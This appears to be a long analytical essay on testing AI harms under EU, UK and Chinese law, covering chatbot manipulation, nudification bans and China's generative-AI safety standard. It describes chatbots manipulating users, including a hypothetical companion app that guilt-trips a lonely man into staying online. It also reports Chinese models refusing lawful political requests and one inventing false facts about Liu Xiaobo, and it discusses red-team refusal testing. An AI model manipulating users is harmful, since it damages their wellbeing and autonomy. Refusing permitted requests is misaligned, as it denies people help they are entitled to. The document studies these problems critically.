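| Technique | Number and accuracy of claims | Six patterns in single replies | Eight tactics in conversations |
| Distorted behaviour | Opinions only | Not measured | Petitions and small payments |
| Impaired ability to decide | Not measured | Not measured | Only hints, from tactics and ratings |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Not measured | Not measured | Group differences in staged choices |
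| Significant harm | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The evidence on impaired decisions is thin. Participants in the policy study rated the chatbot's balance and objectivity on a five-point scale. The average was 3.7 when it was instructed not to deceive and 3.5 when it was instructed to manipulate. The chatbot argued for one side in both cases, which many participants apparently did not notice. A future study could reveal the hidden goal at the end and let participants change their decision. If they kept it, that would be stronger evidence that they had decided freely.

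A randomised experiment can estimate what people would otherwise have done, but only for a group. In the investment study, 52 per cent of those who read the cards staked some of their bonus, compared with 62 per cent of those who talked to the model when it had manipulative instructions. The model therefore increased the number of investors by about ten in every hundred. This doesn't show whose decisions changed, or how many did, since the model may have talked 15 people into investing and five out of it. The law requires only that a changed decision be likely, so a group difference could still be useful evidence if the staged choice resembles the real one, but risking £1 of a researcher's money is not much like risking one's savings.

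### A companion app that pleads with its user

Suppose Daniel, who lives alone, talks every evening to a companion app that plays a friend. Whenever he says he is going to bed, the app replies that it will be lonely without him and asks whether he has stopped caring. He usually stays. After eight months he sleeps badly, no longer sees his friends and is depressed.

The plea uses guilt and a false claim about the software's feelings, so it could well be a manipulative or deceptive technique, even if the app learned it in training and no designer wanted it. The company would reply that Daniel knows he is talking to software and can close the app, but the ban also covers influence that people recognise and cannot resist. It is harder to establish that the pleas substantially impaired his decisions, or that he would otherwise have gone to sleep. He may have been lonely and sleepless before he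 installed the app, and the company is not responsible for causes outside its control that it could not reasonably foresee.

Whether the ban applies probably depends on the harm. In the European Commission's examples, a companion app may be illegal if it uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with possible consequences such as suicidal behaviour. An app that uses a human-like manner to keep people engaged is outside the ban if it avoids other manipulation that is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. After eight months, Daniel's app looks more like the first example, but in its first week it might have been hard to tell which one it resembled.

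DarkBench would probably not distinguish them either. Both apps foster a sense of friendship, so both would score high on user retention. The prompts for that pattern come from people looking for company, so they miss Daniel's problem, which starts when he tries to leave. A persuasion experiment could measure whether nine minutes with the app raised his agreement with "I should stay up and talk", but that would be weak evidence about the effect on his sleep.

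Google DeepMind's method would detect the appeals to guilt. Its results on their effect are less helpful, because guilt may work differently coming from a companion of eight months than from a stranger arguing about farm subsidies. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship among the settings that still need study. They also found that results differed between their three subject areas and between countries, which is another reason not to apply their figures to Daniel.

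### Slow harm and what an ethics board will allow

A single conversation shows little of what happened to Daniel. If each plea keeps him online for ten minutes, one plea looks trivial, but three a night for 200 nights add up to 100 hours. The Commission recognises that psychological harm can accumulate unnoticed, and wants authorities to take cumulative effects into account.

Averages can also hide harm to a vulnerable minority. If two users in a hundred lose three hours of sleep a night and the rest lose none, the average loss is less than four minutes. Very serious harm may be too rare for a study to detect. If it happens to one user in 10,000, an app with five million users will seriously harm 500 people, but a study the size of Google DeepMind's would include only about one such person. Both of the large experiments recruited people who take part in online studies for money, a group that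 may include few people in crisis.

A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. LARA's scenario about the elderly customer tested for this. The ban does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision, so a case about a child would have one fewer element to prove. Loneliness alone does not qualify, so Daniel has to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

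The direct way to measure such harm would be to give a manipulative companion to half of a group of lonely teenagers for a year and see how many became ill, but no ethics board should approve that. Akbulut and colleagues accept that researchers cannot justify causing real harm, and use small, apparent losses as a proxy. They also generated conversations with simulated users, which let them push the model harder than they could with people. In these conversations, the model used the tactics in 64.5 per cent of its replies when instructed to manipulate, but this figure does not measure harm, because simulated users cannot lose sleep or savings.

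A company with an existing app could learn more by removing the pleas for a random half of its users and comparing how the two groups fare over several months. This would remove a suspected cause of harm instead of adding one, although the company would have to end the experiment once it had good evidence that the other half were suffering. It would also need users' consent to ask about their health. Regulators can also examine complaints, chat logs and medical evidence, and if harm is reasonably likely, the law lets them act before it occurs.

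### The case for counting tactics anyway

Such evidence mostly arrives after release. The best argument for counting manipulative tactics is that a developer can do it beforehand. Akbulut and colleagues add that an attempt to bypass somebody's judgement is wrong in itself, even if it fails. A failed attempt breaks the ban only if it is part of a practice likely to cause significant harm, but it is still direct evidence of the ban's first element.

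The rate of 8.8 per cent is a useful warning because the instructions had not called for manipulative tactics. If such tactics occurred independently in each reply, about 60 per cent of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. The model had a hidden goal, so the rate in ordinary conversations may be much lower. The 8.8 per cent figure is more relevant to a company that plans to use a chatbot to sell something.

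The weak link between tactics and results limits what a low rate can show. A developer could lower the rate by training a model to avoid the eight tactics, without reducing its power over people. A high rate is more informative, and it may have legal consequences. The European Commission considers whether a provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable measures against it. If tests before release had shown Daniel's app pleading with users who wanted to leave, and the company had changed nothing, it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen his dependence.

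## Sexual images made without consent, and the limits on testing for them

An authority enforcing the AI Act's ban on manipulation has to show that significant harm followed or was likely. A newer ban, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, does not require this. It depends on whether the person in the image is real and whether they agreed, and neither can be determined from the image alone. Consent is irrelevant for sexual images of children, but a developer who tests whether a model can produce them may commit a crime if the model does so.

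### The prohibitions of 2026

"Nudification" means using AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude. Specialised websites had already offered this for years when, in early 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* describes the EU ban as "direct fallout from the Grok scandal" and gives part of the credit to 57 members of the European Parliament. The Commission's proposed amendments to the AI Act, from November 2025, had not included a ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the Council and the Parliament each added one to its negotiating position in March 2026.

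The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. They took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Point (ba) concerns "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the material's making. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. The maximum fine is the same as for manipulation (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

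A provider breaks these prohibitions if it intends its system to make such material. It also breaks them if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, while the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. A deployer breaks them only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.

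The regulation's recitals settle several questions that a test designer would otherwise have to answer. Realism refers to the person's face, voice or body, not the scene, so the ban covers a lifelike nude of a real woman standing on Mars but not a cartoon of her. Making an existing nude more revealing counts as "manipulation", but changing its background does not. Virtual fitting rooms and medical simulations may show intimate parts if the person has explicitly consented.

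### One image, four legal answers

Suppose that Clara, an adult actress, agrees in writing that a film studio may make one nude scene of her with an image generator, so that she does not have to undress on set. The generator could produce exactly the same image in four situations:

| Who uses the generator | Facts outside the image | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| The film studio | Clara agreed to this scene | Lawful |
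| The film studio | Clara agreed because the producer threatened to replace her | Unlawful, because she did not consent freely |
| A pornography website | Clara agreed only to the film scene | Unlawful |
| An artist who asked for an invented woman | The face resembles Clara's by chance | Lawful for the artist, who did not mean to depict her |

Software that detects nudity would give the same result all four times, and so would software that compares the face with photographs of Clara. Better image recognition cannot restore the lost context.

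If Clara's former boyfriend made the image at home, the ban on use would not normally apply to him, because the Act's duties for deployers exclude purely personal activity. The generator's provider would still need safeguards against such misuse, but punishing him is a matter for criminal law. In the UK, new intimate image offences, including creating such an image of an adult without consent, came into force on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*.

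The provider of a general image generator can avoid the question of consent by refusing every request for a realistic nude of a real person. This also turns away a studio that has the person's consent, but the studio can go to a specialist, and its inconvenience is small compared with the harm to a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude of her. For such a provider, the share of these requests that the model refuses is therefore a fairly good measure of its performance.

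A refusal rate is useless for testing a specialist provider whose product is meant to make intimate images of people who have agreed. Under the regulation's recitals, such a provider is expected to distribute its system in a way that lets it reliably collect and demonstrate consent. An auditor can check that the provider has a consent procedure, which is a control in Buscemi and colleagues' sense. But if the pornography website uploads a forged signature, the procedure may record that Clara consented when she did not.

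It is also hard to test whether an image shows a real person. A developer could compare each image with a database of known faces. But if the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000, comparing an invented face with a million people will produce about ten false matches. The database would also miss victims who are classmates or colleagues rather than celebrities, unless the developer collected photographs of nearly everybody.

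Age is a partial exception, because the 2011 directive also covers material that shows somebody who appears to be a child. Software that estimates age from appearance therefore measures something the law uses. But a real girl of 17 who looks 22 is still a child in law, and no software can reliably determine from her picture that she is under 18.

### Testing without making the images

Lord Hanson, a British Home Office minister, wrote in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they want to test whether a model can produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. As a result, developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail.

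Testers can avoid much of this problem for intimate images of adults by using photographs of volunteers who have consented. A generator that produces nude images of a volunteer will probably also produce them of someone who has not consented. The volunteer's consent makes the test lawful, even though a classifier cannot detect it. Children cannot give such consent, so without a special legal defence developers have to rely on indirect evidence.

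Testers can check the training data by comparing its images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. British border officers search devices in a similar way. According to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the scan takes about 15 seconds and finds only files that are already in a national database. A check of training data would also miss new images. It also examines what the model learned from rather than what it can produce. Image generators can combine things they learned separately, so a clean dataset lowers the risk that a model can produce abuse images but doesn't rule it out.

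Developers can also test a related but lawful ability, such as whether the model can produce nude images of invented adults. A model that cannot is less likely to produce illegal images of children, but if it can, the tester still does not know how it would respond to an illegal request. Because the test measures a general ability rather than the specific harm, it would mark down a generator for adult artists even if it had excellent protections for children.

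A refusal test comes closest to measuring the harm. The tester switches off image generation, sends requests that the system ought to refuse, and counts how many its filters block. If they block 980 out of 1,000, any number of the other 20 might have produced an illegal image, so the failure rate for these requests is between zero and 2 per cent. The tester could find the exact rate only by letting the model generate the images. Like tests for leaked personal data, a refusal test also misses wordings that offenders will try but the tester did not think of.

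### Britain's authorised testers

In November 2025 the British government announced a plan to let technology companies and child safety charities test AI models directly as "authorised testers", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity with permission to search for child abuse images online, welcomed the plan. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The government factsheet gives this as an increase of 26,385 per cent, which implies about 13 the year before. In the first half of 2026 the IWF found more AI-generated images than in the whole of 2025. Better searching may explain part of the growth, but it could hardly explain a 265-fold rise in one year.

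The bill originally covered only child abuse material. The government extended it to extreme pornography and to intimate images made without consent, and Parliament passed it in April 2026. The testing provisions came into force two months later, on 29 June, under the commencement rules of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

These provisions let a minister make regulations that create a defence for people the minister has authorised. Without those regulations, the provisions do not protect any tester from prosecution. The regulations may attach conditions, make it an offence to break them, and allow the minister to suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government promised the House of Lords "rigorous conditions", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The Act does not specify how long a tester may keep an image, who may look at it or how an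 employer should protect the staff who do. These details matter more here than in most testing because each time a model fails, the test creates the material that the law exists to prevent.

The Act also makes it a crime to adapt, possess or supply an image generator optimised for child abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The factsheet mentions a web page linking to such generators, which featured the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. Ministers can use the testing defence to let suitable organisations possess and study these generators. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models in this way and will not criminalise AI developers.

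The main criticism of the Act's testing provisions is that they don't require anyone to test. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, told the BBC that testing "cannot be optional" and called for a mandatory duty on developers. A company that suspects its model would fail has a reason not to apply for authorisation, since a bad result would make it harder to claim later that it did not know. But a general duty to test could lead hundreds of companies, some of them careless, to create and store illegal images. Requiring developers to submit their models to a few authorised specialists would meet the NSPCC's objection with less of this risk.

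Outsiders will not be able to repeat the tests, which was also a weakness of the confidential evaluations for systemic risk. The secrecy is easier to justify here, because publishing the requests that got past the filters would help offenders. But secrecy makes the tester's independence more important. A pass from a charity such as the IWF would be better evidence than one a developer gave its own model.

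EU law requires providers to have adequate safeguards but does not create an EU-wide defence for testing them. The ban on child abuse material does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning a lawful reason for otherwise criminal conduct. According to the regulation's recitals, this can include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, if the purpose is to check compliance with the ban. Because the defence depends on national law, a test that is legal in one member state could be a crime in another. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not create a defence for testing models.

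### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

The EU legislature avoided part of the measurement problem by regulating safeguards instead of individual images. An authority investigating a provider can ask whether the provider could have foreseen sexual images made without consent and what it did to prevent them, without having to establish whether Clara consented to a particular picture. The recitals list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. Most of these leave evidence that an inspector can examine without generating any images.

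But judging whether the safeguards are good enough raises the measurement problem again. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A provider therefore cannot defend a weak filter just by showing that its competitors' filters are equally weak. It has to show that its safeguards make such material less likely, and somebody has to decide how much of a reduction is sufficient. Article 5 itself is stricter, since it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, and a recital cannot override an article.

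"Reproducible" raises a similar question. Suppose one prohibited request in 1,000 gets past the filters and produces an image. A user who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and if all users make a million attempts between them, they will obtain about 1,000 images. The regulation does not specify whether a result this rare counts as reproducible, and the answer may reasonably differ between a hobbyist's free tool and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

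The duty to correct misuse relies on better evidence than any test before release. A woman who reports a fake nude of herself knows whether she consented, which the image alone can't show. An authority can then measure how long the provider took to respond and check whether the same request still produces such images. The duty helps only victims who find out that the images exist, and only after the harm has begun. It also works poorly for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't fix copies on other people's computers. Under the recitals, what is reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the model.

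An authority hardly needs to test dedicated nudification sites, because they advertise their purpose and the ban covers systems with that purpose whatever safeguards they have. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU when the ban came into force. The article was published on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, which is too soon to judge enforcement. But to close these sites, authorities need the power to reach their operators, wherever they are, rather than a better test.

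## China's test for generative AI: 31 listed risks and fixed pass rates

EU law requires providers of image generators to prevent sexual images made without consent, but it doesn't specify how often a safeguard may fail. China's 2023 rules for generative AI are as broad as anything in the EU AI Act, but a state committee has converted them into 31 listed risks, minimum numbers of test questions and fixed pass rates.

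### From five duties to 31 risks

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property, business ethics and other people's rights, and make their services more transparent and accurate. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed this registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Kaplow's cost argument supports using a rule for so many similar cases.

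The Measures don't specify what a model must do to pass. In February 2024 a committee of China's national standards agency filled this gap with a technical document, TC260-003, published as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, although its purpose is to support registration. This standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sorts the 31 risks into five groups that match the five duties in Article 4:

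| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Sex, age, health, region, occupation | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 100 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical and mental health | 140 |
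| Needs of specific services | 2 | Seriously wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

The first group mixes material that many countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism, with political criticism that would be ordinary elsewhere. The test for the second group is narrower than the law. Article 4 requires providers to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data and run their services, but the test covers only discriminatory content in the model's answers. A model that writes respectfully about women but ranks their CVs below men's could pass. Many Western bias benchmarks also measure what a model writes instead of whether it discriminates.

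Forty-one organisations drafted the 2025 standard, including universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and companies that have to pass the test, such as Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Regulated companies help to write standards in Europe too, but the public still cannot find out who sits on JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards. The Chinese standard lists all 41 organisations and names the main individual drafters.

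### What changed between the two versions

The 2025 standard keeps the same list of risks and main thresholds. It adds about 25 pages of methods, which set out what an assessor should examine for each requirement and what result to expect. It also combines two software checks, one using keywords and one using a classifier, so the minimum number of answers to check falls from 3,000 to 2,000.

The test became more rigid in some respects. Under the 2024 document, a provider that used a different safeguard could explain it and prove that it worked equally well, but the 2025 methods allow only a result of "compliant" or "non-compliant". The test became looser in other respects. The refusal rates moved from the main text to an appendix "for reference", and providers may now decide how many prohibited requests a user can make before the provider suspends their service. The 2024 document set that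 limit at three in a row or five in a day.

The 2024 document also told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological and chemical weapons. It included no test for any of these, and the 2025 standard drops the passage. An answer that explained how to make nerve gas might still count as promoting terrorism or as other illegal content. But China's list has no separate entry for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, all of which signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must assess.

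### One assessment in numbers

The provider prepares the test itself. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, a bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, another of at least 500 that it must answer, and a library of at least 10,000 keywords. The provider updates the keywords weekly and the questions monthly. These updates guard against one kind of drift, the test going out of date, much better than a European standard that takes years to revise.

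The assessor then draws random samples:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Threshold | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | 95% refused | 15 answers |
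| Questions the model must answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused | 15 refusals |

The rules allow 10 per cent of a model's answers to be unsafe in the test, but they do not permit unsafe answers in a running service. Under Article 14 of the Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content has to stop it, however well its model scored. The Diplomat (2025) applies the test threshold to a running service when it jokes that users who want to discuss Taiwan can wait for the unsafe 10 per cent.

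The 10 per cent is also a poor guide to everyday use, because the test questions deliberately cover risky subjects. Suppose a service answers 10 million questions a day and one in 1,000 is as risky as those in the test. A model that only just passed would then give about 1,000 unsafe answers a day, or about 10,000 if one question in 100 were that risky. The test does not measure what users ask, so it cannot show which figure is closer. It also uses the model's raw output, before any filter, so the number of unsafe answers that reach users may be much smaller.

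Neither document gives a reason for setting the threshold at 90 per cent. A model just below it can pass by luck. If a model would fail 220 of the 2,000 questions (11 per cent), it has about a 9 per cent chance of passing a test on a random half of the bank. The standard sets no limit on repeated draws, and over eight draws the model has about an even chance of passing at least once.

### Equal weight for unequal harms

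Each failure lowers the score by one point in 1,000, whether the answer reveals a trade secret or encourages a suicidal user. Suppose the bank has exactly 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 20 for each of the seven risks to other people's rights. About 70 of these 140 questions would appear in a sample of 1,000. A model could fail all of them, including those on privacy, defamation and mental health, and still score about 93 per cent.

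The refusal test is a second check, but it only has to cover core socialist values and discrimination. It can also miss a failure on a single risk. If 20 of 500 questions are about the promotion of terrorism, about 12 will appear in a sample of 300. A model could answer all 12 and still be within the 15 answers it is allowed. These are extreme cases, and a company that knew of such a gap would probably fix it, but the overall score would not reveal it. Separate thresholds for each risk would solve most of this problem but would need larger samples.

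The standard also recommends that providers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. This is sensible engineering, but the test results may become a less reliable measure of safety, because nothing requires providers to keep the training questions separate from the assessment questions.

A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so a model that refused every question would score 100 per cent on the main test. The drafters evidently saw this, because they also set a maximum refusal rate for questions the model should answer. These must include questions on China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups, and on gender and health. Few regulators have set a numerical limit on excessive caution, and this limit is one of the test's best features. However, the provider writes these questions too, so it can cover history by asking when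 the Ming dynasty began rather than what happened in 1989.

### Harms without a wrong answer

Some harms do not appear in any single answer. Article 10 of the Measures requires providers to prevent children from becoming addicted to generative AI or relying on it too much. The standard implements this by requiring that guardians can set restrictions, such as a limit on usage time. An assessor can check that the setting exists, but not whether parents use it or whether children become less dependent. The standard has no equivalent for adults. The harm to the lonely user whose companion app kept him awake would have to fall under the entry for physical and mental health, but an assessor might find each of the app's pleas harmless on its own.

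Job loss is a clearer case of omission, since neither the Measures nor the standard covers it. If a translation service puts 10,000 translators out of work, every one of its translations may still be accurate, polite and lawful, so a larger question bank could not detect the harm. Employment statistics could, but they would not show which model was responsible.

### What Chinese models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in up to 100 separate conversations. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 per cent of the time, and the other five refused 0 to 2.8 per cent of the time. The gap was much smaller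 for 30 less sensitive questions, so differences in general ability or caution do not fully explain it.

Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Under the standard, this answer should fail as false information, but the test would catch it only if the provider included a question about Liu. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, perhaps because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

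Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, before TC260-003 existed, so its thresholds cannot have caused their refusals. Pan and Xu do not claim that the Measures caused the refusals either, since training data and companies' own choices may have contributed.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment using requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition. The versions of each request differed only in the place names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China, 24.0 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in an invented place.

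The models refused 59.7 per cent of requests to organise people and 32.6 per cent of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise support for the government, so the refusals did not only block criticism of it. But they also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Three of the models could usually make this distinction, correctly classifying such criticism as not mobilising anyone about 95 per cent of the time, but they did not apply it in their refusals.

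Counting refusals also misses evasive answers, such as those that direct the user to official channels. In Chinese, 23 per cent of the political answers neither refused nor helped, compared with 2 per cent in English. Because the standard does not define a refusal, evasive responses might count as answers. They contain no listed risk, so a model could become less useful without scoring lower.

American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 22.9 per cent of requests set in China and none set in a foreign democracy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged sensitive Chinese topics more often than any other category, most commonly for violence. Some refusals may therefore come from general caution about subjects that involve repression rather than from Chinese law.

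Even so, the Chinese results are hard to reconcile with the standard, which requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and to answer all others. A lawful petition does not seem obviously extreme. One likely explanation is that a subversive answer could bring the company a government penalty, while an unnecessary refusal does little more than annoy a user. Liu and colleagues consider this kind of precaution plausible, but their experiment cannot separate it from the effects of training data or general safety training.

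### Objections to the law and objections to the test

Critics of Chinese AI regulation often object to what the law protects. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes a system that requires companies to keep politically sensitive material out of training data and filter it from answers. A more accurate test would not answer this objection. If it is wrong to stop people from harming "the national image", such a test does more damage, because it helps companies suppress that speech more thoroughly.

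The objections to equal weights, self-written questions and training for the test do not depend on which risks are listed. They would apply equally if the list contained only fraud, racism and instructions for making bombs, and a supporter of the Chinese government has as much reason to make them as a critic. Fixed thresholds could also be used to enforce a list of harms chosen by a democratic parliament, so China's use of them for censorship is not a good reason to dismiss them.

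Fixed thresholds have advantages over letting each company decide how much bias or systemic risk to accept, as the draft European standard on bias and the Code of Practice do. In China, a start-up and a large company face the same 90 per cent threshold, and anyone can read it and argue that it is too low. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes TC260-003 as a clear standard for the assessment that Article 17 requires. A published threshold also gives a company something to cite when an official demands more. Vague rules can restrict speech, a problem that The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) raises, because companies that don't know exactly what is prohibited tend to block more than the rules require.

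Chinese companies also face tests beyond the published one. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) reports that officials themselves question models about sensitive political topics and President Xi Jinping. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported in July 2024 that the regulator required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that their models would refuse. Both requirements are at least ten times the published minimums, and about half of the questions to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A company can therefore meet the published standard and still fail, for reasons it may not be able to predict.

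The regulator could remove some of this uncertainty by publishing a common set of questions that every model must answer. The usual reasons for keeping test questions secret apply to prohibited questions, but barely to questions about history or health that the state considers acceptable. If companies trained on those acceptable questions, their models would answer more of them.
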